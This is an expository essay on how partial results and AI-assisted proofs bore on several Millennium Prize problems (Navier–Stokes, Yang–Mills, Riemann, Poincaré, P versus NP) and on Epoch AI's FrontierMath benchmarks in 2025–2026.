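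Computer-assisted work of this kind became the dominant approach. Before September 2026, it probably contributed most by changing what experts believed. Diego Córdoba, who works in Madrid, told the magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity, and he called the cylinder result the first really serious claim of one. But Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa reached the next milestone without computers.

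Their method builds a flow in layers, each finer than the one before. On Mastodon, Tao (2026) described how the slower, larger-scale part of the flow makes the fine ripples grow exponentially, until they dominate and can amplify a still finer layer. Infinitely many layers fit into a finite time, producing a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth outside force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough. In *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (2023), Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa obtained blow-up with a force that has well-behaved first derivatives but may lack second ones. With Fan Zheng, they later extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with much weaker friction, again with a rough force.

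Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge spent about a year trying to make the force smooth, with AI models doing much of the mathematics. They started with a simpler equation for fluid seeping through a porous material. On 22 August 2026 Lean verified their proof for the Euler equations, and they published it on 7 September. The earlier work clearly carried over to this step, because they used the layered method and improved the one feature where it fell short. Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for the ideas.

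### OpenAI's 88 hours

OpenAI published its proof of (C) and (D) the next day. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems, and gave the different versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups of agents.

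Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours. A larger group of around 10,000 agents running at once produced the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. OpenAI counts 88 hours from the launch of its first agents to the proof, though some reports give the impression that the larger group worked for 88 hours after the Euler result. OpenAI needed another 17 hours to check the proof in Lean with a different model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, which is more than the prize is worth. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

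OpenAI used the Euler result much as a funder might use a milestone. After the agents solved Euler, the company judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution to read. It also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. The agents then succeeded, but it is impossible to say how much the Euler result contributed, because they also had more computing and a stronger model.

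The proof starts from a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long thread as it spins faster. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains how the agents turned this into a solution. The vortex alone does not satisfy the equations, and the mismatch grows without limit as blow-up approaches, as though some of the momentum were missing. Bursts of very fine ripples, called pulses, supply the missing momentum. A ripple shaped like cos x averages to zero, but the equations contain products of velocities, and cos² x averages to one half. Ripples can therefore transport momentum on average even though their velocity averages to zero.

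The vortex amplifies each pulse and viscosity then damps it, so the pulse stays confined to a small region and a short time. The pulses cancel the main part of the mismatch but introduce smaller errors, which further rounds of correction reduce. What remains is the outside force, which fades quickly enough near the singularity to be smooth. The speed rises at least in proportion to 1 divided by the time left before the singularity to the power (1+δ)/2, where δ is a positive number below 1/200. When the time left falls by a factor of 100, this lower bound rises by a factor of just over 10.

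Accounts differ on how much of the method came from the earlier milestones. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) described the strategy as closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. Lei and Ren, who had by then worked through the proof in detail, see a larger difference. In both methods a slow flow amplifies fast ripples. In the layered method, as Tao noted, the ripples hardly affect the slower flow, but OpenAI's proof includes them for their effect on the vortex. Lei and Ren point out that using ripples to supply a missing average is central to convex integration, a technique that other mathematicians had developed to construct very rough solutions and that nobody had listed as a step towards (C). So some of the method probably came from the earlier blow-up results, but an important part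 has a different origin.

Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI benefited from information about his unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

### The official question and the one experts had in mind

Fefferman said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. He wrote (C) himself, so it would be hard to argue that OpenAI had misread it. The objection is that most specialists cared about a different question. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported on the day of the announcement that most experts leave the force out when they state the problem, because they assume it doesn't affect whether blow-up happens. The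 magazine predicted that some of them would say the proof had used a loophole.

Later work has weakened this objection a little. On 27 November Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, showed that the force can be arbitrarily weak if the fluid is already moving at the start. The force fades near the singularity, so they can choose a starting time shortly before blow-up, when hardly any force is left, and then rescale the flow. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, found that every smooth solution has another close to it, with the same initial velocity, that blows up under a smooth force. "Close" is meant in a technical sense that allows large differences on very small scales. Neither result removes the force completely. Each weaker force in Lei and Ren's argument comes with a different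 initial flow, and these flows are not guaranteed to approach one that blows up without a force.

So the unforced question stayed open in September. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page proof of unforced blow-up, which Claude had produced under their guidance. The proof depends on a numerical calculation that they had not released a day later (Faisal, 2026, *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*). In a post that day, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked the new results by how well people had digested them and put this proof second, behind a readable, Lean-checked proof of unforced Euler blow-up.

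There is little sign in the mathematics that solving the forced problem made the unforced one easier, although the two solutions came within eleven weeks of each other. According to Lei and Ren, the unforced flow repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and its speed grows no faster than 1 divided by the square root of the remaining time. The flow in OpenAI's proof speeds up slightly faster, so the two singularities are of different types. The unforced proof also depends on numerical calculation, which makes it look more like the computer-assisted work that the forced proofs had bypassed. Rapid improvement in AI models is a likelier reason for the timing than help from the forced result, although the same two mathematicians had also just spent a year on closely related problems.

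Anyone who compared (A) with (C) in 2000 could see that only (C) allowed a force. Most specialists ignored the difference because they thought it harmless, and the few who took it seriously found a productive new line of research. If the institute had required f = 0 throughout, the official problem would have matched the experts' question, but the September proof would not have counted towards the prize. Whether allowing a force was a mistake depends on whether (C) was meant as an end goal or as a step towards the unforced question. Fefferman seems to have meant it as an end goal, since he thought his four claims retained "the heart of the problem".

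The reasons for caring about the problem had also shifted. An official statement can fix a problem's wording for decades while the problem becomes less important to the people who posed it. In his 2026 essay *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, which predates the proof, Trefethen argued that research since 2000 had made any possible singularity look so contrived, and perhaps so unstable, that few people expected to meet one in a real fluid. If someone proved that singularities exist, he thought, the next scientific task would be to understand why they matter so little in practice.

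The institute has not paid anybody yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, called the problem "apparently" settled and the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". Even if a journal had accepted OpenAI's proof on the day it appeared, the two-year wait would have lasted until September 2028. Mathematicians are already developing the human understanding that the institute wants. Lei and Ren first wrote a two-part account of OpenAI's argument, claiming no original mathematics, and by the end of November they had replaced large parts of the argument with simpler ones.

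### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

The Yang–Mills problem, from particle physics, has two parts. A solver must construct a mathematically rigorous quantum theory of the kind physicists use for the strong nuclear force, and then prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated construction. A group led by the physicist David Gross examined the Lean version and reported on 10 November that the theory satisfies the Wightman axioms, a standard set of requirements for a quantum field theory. The first part is therefore proved, but the mass gap is still open.

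This earns no prize money under the rules, because only a complete solution qualifies and the small award is for counterexamples. In late November, MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* showed that the institute still listed Yang–Mills as "unsolved", the same label it gave the Hodge conjecture, so readers of the list alone could not tell that half of one problem was done.

An all-or-nothing prize can also discourage people from publishing. A mathematician who had constructed the theory and wanted the million dollars would have a reason to keep the construction quiet while looking for the mass gap, because publishing it would help competitors finish first. The rule on earlier work reduces this worry, but a share at the institute's discretion is much less certain than a prize. OpenAI's decision to publish is poor evidence about whether the prize discourages others, because the company has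 already spent several times the prize money on Navier–Stokes and declined to claim the prize, so it is unlikely to hold back half a proof for a million dollars.

If the institute had offered $500,000 for each part, it might have paid half the money for a construction that the final solution did not use. The gap must hold for the same theory that the solver constructs, and nobody yet knows whether OpenAI's construction is convenient for proving it. The eventual winner may have to build the theory differently.

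## Partial results on the Poincaré conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

Three other problems on the Clay Institute's list had long histories of partial results before 2000. Mathematicians have since proved the Poincaré conjecture, so we can compare its partial results with the argument that finally worked. The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP are still open, but researchers working on P versus NP have proved theorems about why their own partial results stopped short.

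### The Poincaré conjecture, from five dimensions down to three

Any loop of string on the surface of a ball shrinks to a point when pulled tight. On a doughnut, a loop that passes through the hole gets stuck. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether the same test identifies a sphere one dimension up. The conjecture, in MathWorld's wording, is that every closed, simply connected 3-manifold is homeomorphic to the 3-sphere. A 3-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space close up. It is closed if it is finite and has no edge, and simply connected if every loop in it shrinks to a point. The 3-sphere is the set of all points at distance 1 from a centre in four-dimensional space. Two spaces are homeomorphic if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one.

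Mathematicians also asked the question in higher dimensions, where spheres of every lower dimension inside the space must shrink to a point, as well as loops. The proofs came in descending order of dimension, although one might expect higher dimensions to be harder. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), Stephen Smale settled dimensions five and up in 1961, Michael Freedman settled dimension four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman settled dimension three in 2002 and 2003.

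Smale broke the space into simple pieces and cancelled them in pairs until only two balls remained, glued along their surfaces to form a sphere. To cancel a pair, he had to remove unwanted crossings between surfaces inside the space. Hassler Whitney's trick does this by stretching a two-dimensional disc between two crossings and sliding one surface across it, but it fails if the disc runs into itself. In five or more dimensions, a small nudge separates two sheets of the disc that touch, because 2 + 2 is less than 5. In four dimensions, two sheets can cross at single points that no nudge removes, as two lines can in a plane. In three dimensions, they cross along curves.

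Freedman made the trick work in four dimensions. Andrew Casson had suggested repairing each self-crossing with another disc, which crosses itself in turn, and so on for ever. Freedman proved that the resulting infinite tower is homeomorphic to an ordinary thickened disc. This extended Smale's method from five dimensions to four, but the tower is so crumpled that Freedman's match with the sphere, though continuous, may not be smooth. Nobody found a similar repair in three dimensions.

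The method that worked there came from Richard Hamilton, who introduced the Ricci flow in 1982, the year of Freedman's theorem. It is the equation

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g),

where g is the rule for measuring distances in the space and Ric(g) describes its curvature. The flow evens out curvature much as heat flow evens out temperature. A round 3-sphere of radius r₀ stays round and shrinks, with r² = r₀² − 4t, so a sphere of radius 2 vanishes at t = 1. Hamilton proved that any closed 3-manifold whose Ricci curvature is positive everywhere becomes rounder and rounder as it shrinks. If it is also simply connected, it must have been a sphere all along.

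This is the Poincaré conjecture with one extra assumption. Without the assumption, a thin neck can pinch off before the rest of the space becomes round. Hamilton proposed stopping the flow, cutting the neck, capping the ends and starting again, but he couldn't rule out one kind of pinching, called the cigar, where the cut would not work. Perelman found a quantity that never decreases along the flow and used it to exclude the cigar. He then showed that any finite stretch of time needs only finitely many cuts, and that a simply connected space disappears in finite time. When the Clay Institute awarded him the prize in 2010, he turned it down and said that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own.

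The two series of partial results made the problem easier in different ways. Smale and Freedman changed the dimension and used techniques that depended on it. Hamilton kept the dimension and added a specific assumption about curvature that later researchers could try to remove. In 1982, Freedman's theorem would have looked like a much larger step towards the full conjecture, since it completed a whole dimension while Hamilton's covered a special class of shapes. Hamilton's choice is also easier to praise in hindsight, because topologists had already spent decades working in dimension three and producing partial results that never led to a proof.

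Freedman's 1982 theorem left open whether a four-dimensional space that matches the sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. In 1956 John Milnor had found seven-dimensional spaces that are homeomorphic to the sphere but don't match it smoothly. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released a proof that such a space also exists in dimension four. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample, and that OpenAI's six accompanying papers extend the result to infinitely many. According to Go Check Yourself, the papers take two routes, one through invariants that grew out of knot theory and the other through equations for magnetic monopoles. The result means that the stronger, smooth version of the conjecture, which Freedman's theorem seemed to support, is false in dimension four.

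### Two ways to approach the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ..., which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum does not converge. A zero is a value of s at which the function equals 0. *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) states the hypothesis that every zero in the critical strip, where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, lies on the critical line, where the real part is exactly ½.

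Each zero adds a wave to the count of prime numbers up to x, and the wave's height grows roughly like x to the power β, where β is the zero's real part. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so a zero with real part 0.4 would imply another with real part 0.6. If all the zeros have real part ½, the primes are as evenly spread as they can be.

One series of partial results concerns how many zeros lie on the critical line. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many do, and Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that these make up a positive share of all the zeros. Norman Levinson raised the proven share above one third in 1974, and Brian Conrey raised it above two fifths in 1989. Over the next three decades it rose by less than one percentage point.

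In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. After its first 650 ideas failed, Sumner told it to try again, and it worked for a day and a half, coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The result combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work on a technique that Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973. Montgomery had to assume the Riemann hypothesis, but later mathematicians removed that assumption. Claude built an expression that is positive for contributions from zeros on the line and negative for those off it, then bounded how large the negative part could be.

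Even a share of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, so the share is only a proxy for progress toward a proof. The share is a limit taken over more and more zeros, and it can be 100% while infinitely many zeros lie off the line. In the same sense, perfect squares make up 0% of whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of them. A single zero off the line would make the hypothesis false without changing the percentage.

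The other series of results concerns regions that contain no zeros. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved that no zero has real part exactly 1. This was enough to prove the prime number theorem, that there are about x/log x primes below x. Three years later de la Vallée Poussin proved that there are also no zeros in a thin region of the strip next to that line, whose width at height t is proportional to 1/log t. At height 10¹⁰⁰ the region is a tenth as wide as at height 10¹⁰. Ivan Vinogradov and Nikolai Korobov found a somewhat wider region in 1958, but its width also shrinks towards zero, and for 68 years nobody could exclude zeros from a strip of fixed width, however thin.

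### From 7/8 to ½ in 45 days

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included a 199-page proof that no zero of the zeta function has real part above 7/8. By mirror symmetry, no zero in the strip has real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues explain that the number of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x to the power 7/8. For x = 10²⁴, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes. Ignoring smaller factors, the new theorem limits the error in the predicted count to about 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

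Mathematicians call a theorem of this kind, with any fixed number below 1 in place of 7/8, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Lean had checked the proof, and within two weeks number theorists had also worked through it by hand, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called the theorem very strong and wrote that "no one ever imagined" a proof of it that did not also settle the full hypothesis. In other words, experts had not thought of it as a milestone, because they expected that any idea strong enough to rule out zeros in a strip of fixed width would prove the full hypothesis.

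Alpöge released the full proof 45 days later, on 20 November. It covers the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of related functions. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean code, because Claude's attempts at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis. By then, several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

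Few people had predicted this from the partial results. In August, Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American judged the problem "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the full proof as a huge surprise even after the October theorem. The August assessments may well have been right about the techniques, but they did not account for how fast the models were improving, so anyone who used them to estimate when the hypothesis would be proved would have been badly wrong.

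### What the November proof used

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, sets out how the rest of the proof follows from its one hard part, an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes. The limit holds for x from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y, and in these ranges the sum grows only slightly faster than √x. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the sum swing widely enough to exceed the limit in at least one of these ranges. So there are no zeros to the right of the line and, by symmetry, none to the left.

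In its final form, the proof belongs with the search for zero-free regions, but its methods come from elsewhere. In the 1940s André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary approach to it. The problem comes down to counting the points on a curve. Stepanov constructed a function of degree D that vanishes m times over at each of the N points. The number of zeros, counting repeats, can't exceed the degree, so mN ≤ D, and a large m gives a tight limit on N.

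Vanishing several times over is defined using derivatives, and nobody knew a useful way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated differentiation with theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. The proof chains together about √x of these lifts. The guide to the Lean code lists two other sets of tools: representations of Galois groups and limits on the size of certain algebraic objects attached to them. Tao's first impression was that the proof used the full power of modern work in these areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

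It is not yet clear whether the proof uses the 7/8 theorem, or whether the work on the share of zeros contributed to it. Unlike an ordinary paper, the Lean code has no list of references, because it builds directly on a single general library. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), includes a census of the published results behind the proof. But the guide is unfinished, and it derives the central limit on primes from thirteen statements that it does not prove. The list of results the proof depends on may also shrink, because on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

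Some evidence suggests that later work drew on a less prominent part of the October release. One argument there ruled out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1. A stronger result made its conclusion redundant, but Alpöge recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without the repeated vanishing, and he and Claude began trying to restore the repetition. This account is one participant's hurried recollection. If it is accurate, a funder who rewarded only the strongest result on zeros would have overlooked the one that helped most.

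The results also overlap in the people and models involved. Alpöge was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who checked Claude's August result, and he had spent the year using AI on hard problems. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wondered how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing, and guessed "surely some of both". Neither explanation would make the August or October result a cause of the November one. All three results came from rapidly improving models within about three months, so their closeness in time is weak evidence that each made the next possible.

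### P versus NP and circuits with something missing

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes in polynomial time. For example, a computer can easily check whether a particular assignment of true and false to 100 variables satisfies a logical formula, but finding such an assignment by trial and error could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰. The P versus NP problem asks whether every question in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists think not, but the problem remains open.

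One way to prove that P and NP differ is to study circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that compute a yes-or-no answer from n input bits. Every question in P has circuits whose size grows polynomially with n, so finding one question in NP that needs larger circuits would be enough. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function needs circuits of exponential size, but his counting argument does not identify a particular one. For specific functions in NP, the best lower bound for unrestricted circuits was only about 3.1n gates in 2022.

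Researchers made much faster progress on restricted circuits. In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that no polynomial-size circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Andrew Yao soon raised the lower bound on circuit size to an exponential one, and Johan Håstad then made it nearly optimal. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that circuits without NOT gates need more than polynomial size to detect large cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Detecting large cliques is among the hardest problems in NP, so this result looked very close to a proof that P and NP are different.

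However, Razborov found a similar lower bound for perfect matching, the problem of deciding whether all the points in a network can be paired off along its connections. Matching is in P, so ordinary circuits of polynomial size can solve it. Proving that a problem is hard for circuits without NOT gates therefore does not show that it is hard for circuits with them.

### Proofs that certain proofs cannot work

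Computer scientists have also identified kinds of argument that cannot settle the question. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described the earliest of these barriers, relativization, in 1975. They imagined giving every computer the same black box, which instantly answers some fixed set of questions. They found one box for which P equals NP and another for which the two differ. Many arguments in the field work the same way whatever box the computers have. One of these proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. But an argument of this kind can't prove that P and NP differ, because it would also prove that they differ for the first box, where they are equal.

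Natural proofs, which Razborov and Steven Rudich described in 1994, are a barrier that applies directly to the circuit results. A function of n bits has a truth table with 2ⁿ entries, one for each possible input. Razborov and Rudich noticed that the lower bounds for parity and similar functions all relied on some property of truth tables with these features:

- No function with small circuits of the kind under study has the property.
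- A computer can test a truth table for it in time polynomial in the table's length.
- A reasonable share of all possible functions have it.

The parity proof is an example. For any small circuit with few layers, one can fix most of the inputs so that the output no longer depends on the rest. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any remaining input changes the output. The useful property is therefore that no way of fixing most of the inputs makes the output constant. A computer can test for this property by trying every option. Each input is fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left free, which gives 3ⁿ possibilities. For n = 20 that is about 3.5 billion, compared with about a million entries in the truth table, so the test is practical. A function chosen at random almost certainly has the property, because its outputs have no pattern that would make them constant once most inputs are fixed.

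Suppose a property like this works against every polynomial-size circuit. Cryptographers believe they can build pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits and a secret key, and whose truth tables no practical test can distinguish from random ones. None of these functions would have the property, because their circuits are small, but many truly random functions would. Testing for the property would therefore distinguish the two and break the cryptography. (The cryptography has to withstand tests that read the entire truth table, which designers can achieve with a longer key if the underlying problem is hard enough.) So if pseudorandom functions this secure exist, no natural proof can show that a question in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

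Success on an easier case can show that a method will not work on the general one. A natural proof against a restricted class of circuits also proves that the class is too weak to produce secure pseudorandom functions. The parity proof worked because circuits with few layers cannot produce output that looks random, but general circuits can, as far as anyone knows. More proofs of the same kind would only identify more classes of circuit that are too weak for cryptography, and would not add up to a result about general circuits.

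The barrier depends on an unproved belief about cryptography, and it does not cover proofs that use a special feature of one function or a property too slow to test. A third barrier, which Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson called algebrization, closed off one promising alternative. Around 1990 researchers had learned to get past relativization by rewriting logical formulas as polynomials, which led to major theorems about how a powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak computer. Aaronson and Wigderson showed in 2008 that these arguments still hold when a black box is added, provided that the computers may query a polynomial version of it. They then found that P equals NP with some boxes of this type and not with others.

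Barrier results show that a method cannot reach the goal on its own, which an ordinary list of milestones does not. Tao's altered fluid equations did this for Navier–Stokes, by showing that the known energy law was not enough to prove smoothness, but computer scientists have done it more systematically. The barriers seem to have changed what they attempt. In 2010 Ryan Williams proved a lower bound on circuit size in an unusual way. He showed that if an algorithm can analyse a class of circuits even slightly faster than trial and error, then some hard question has no small circuits in that class. He then found such an algorithm for circuits with few layers and gates that count in remainders. Many researchers regard the proof as evading all three barriers, although nobody knows whether those circuits are strong enough for the natural-proofs barrier to apply. The hard question is also far outside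 NP, in a class where even checking an answer may take exponential time.

### Lower bounds in 2026

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues the results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring subjects from OpenAI's October release. It includes several new lower bounds, all for restricted models. One extends the parity result to quantum circuits with a fixed number of layers. Another concerns the permanent and the determinant, two formulas for combining the entries of a square grid of numbers. Researchers expect that writing the permanent of an n-by-n grid as a determinant requires a grid whose size grows faster than any power of n, which would be an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The new lower bound on that size grows like n³, improving on the previous n².

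The catalogue lists no lower bound for unrestricted circuits. The barriers do not rule out results about weaker models, so the proofs for those models do not show that their methods avoid the barriers. It is not yet clear whether any of the methods could extend to stronger models.

The result on circuits with three layers is most plausibly a step, because researchers know what a stronger version would prove. Since the 1980s, the best lower bounds on the size of such circuits had been about 2 to the power √n, and the new bound has a larger exponent. Leslie Valiant proved in 1977 that if the exponent for a specific function grew faster than n/log log n, that function also couldn't be computed by a much broader class of circuits, those with size proportional to n and a number of layers proportional to log n. Even that would leave P versus NP open, since a problem in P may need circuits of size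 n² or n³.

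## Graded tests of AI in mathematics: FrontierMath and open problems

Nobody can say exactly what an AI would have to do for mathematicians to agree that it can do mathematical research. Solving open problems is the part of research that outsiders can check most easily. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, lists other parts, such as building theories, training students and understanding the world. He argues that problem-solving used to be a good proxy for the rest, because work on a hard problem usually produced new techniques, people trained in them and eventually textbooks. He expects this link to weaken if AI companies pursue solutions for their own sake.

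The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to measure the problem-solving part with a family of tests called FrontierMath. The original test has four tiers of problems whose answers the problem-setters already know. Open Problems, launched in January 2026, consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. FrontierMath Erdős followed in September, with a fixed set of unsolved conjectures and the same budget for every model.

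### Problems with known answers

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them private. A model can reason at length and run code, but must finish by submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. Each correct answer earns one point, with no credit for reasoning.

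Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, of which Epoch published two and used the other 48 for scoring. Some of the problems would take an expert weeks to solve. The table lists selected scores.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | – |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 9 of 48 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | – |
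| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 20 of 48 |
| September 2026 | – | – | All |

The first and third scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the second from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the fourth from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The rise is real, but the scores are not strictly comparable. Eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts had technical errors, and Epoch marked most of those attempts as wrong. In November 2025, Epoch let models use ten times as much text to think, because they kept reaching the limit. The last column also uses a looser standard than the score, since it counts a problem as solved if any model got it right in any run.

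OpenAI paid for the test and has 28 of its 48 problems, along with their solutions. The March results do not suggest that this access gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld, though the difference is not statistically significant.

A model can reach a correct answer without doing the intended work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the argument. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Looking up a paper is a normal part of research, so the solution was legitimate, but the problem was easier than its tier implied.

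In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. It released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so it had found errors in 147 of the original 350, or 42%. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

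If all 19 faults had caused Epoch to mark a right answer wrong, a perfect model could have scored only about 62% on Tier 4. The true effect was probably smaller, because some errors were less serious. Such errors make models look weaker than they are, and they matter more as models improve. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that in October 2025 Epoch judged less than 70% of FrontierMath to be within reach of the models of the time. Some of the rest may have been out of reach only because the statement or the answer was wrong. This was clearly the case for one of the public problems, where several models had correctly answered the question as misprinted.

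### Grading open problems by importance

The task in each of the Open Problems is to find an object or an algorithm that is hard to find but that a purpose-built program, called a verifier, can check. Epoch uses verifiers because it has no answers to compare with. One task is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a particular group called M₂₃. Nobody knew how to find one, but a computer can quickly test any candidate.

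The pilot had 14 problems, and by the end of July 2026 there were 50. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four levels of notability:

- **Moderately Interesting:** someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the field would be content if a typical paper of theirs solved a problem of this standard. The solution would probably attract little attention outside the subfield.
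- **Major Advance:** the median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to learn at least the outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** the median mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

These levels grade how much a solution would matter and don't directly measure how hard it would be to find. To gauge difficulty in the pilot, Epoch separately asked the contributing mathematicians to guess how long the best-suited person, working full time, would need to have an even chance of success. The shortest answer was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that the mathematicians thought their guesses might be no better than noise.

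Important open problems are usually difficult, because people work hard on important problems and solve the easy ones. But a more important problem can be easier than a less important one, so a solution at a high level does not imply that the levels below it have become easy.

These are examples of what people and AI systems have solved at each level:

| Level | Problem | Date | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
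| Moderately Interesting | A Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by Kevin Barreto and Liam Price |
| Solid Result | The 2-adic absolute Galois group | July 2026 | David Turturean, mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro |
| Major Advance | A polynomial with symmetry group M₂₃ | August 2026 | Huang and colleagues, working with AI |
| Breakthrough | An algorithm to recognise knots with unknotting number 1 | – | Epoch withdrew the problem in July 2026 |

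The three solutions came in ascending order of importance, as expected if the levels also track difficulty. But this order would occur by chance one time in six, as would the complete reversal in the story about Hilbert's forecast.

Another solution in August was a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic credited it to three people and Claude. Another problem on the list amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which OpenAI did on 4 December.

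### Rules that changed after the solutions arrived

Epoch anticipated that people might downgrade a problem once an AI had solved it. It called the pilot "essentially a preregistration" of how interesting the problems were, and when two levels seemed plausible, it chose the lower one. It also listed in advance what would make a solution less impressive, such as a forgotten paper that already contained most of the solution or an enormous computer search.

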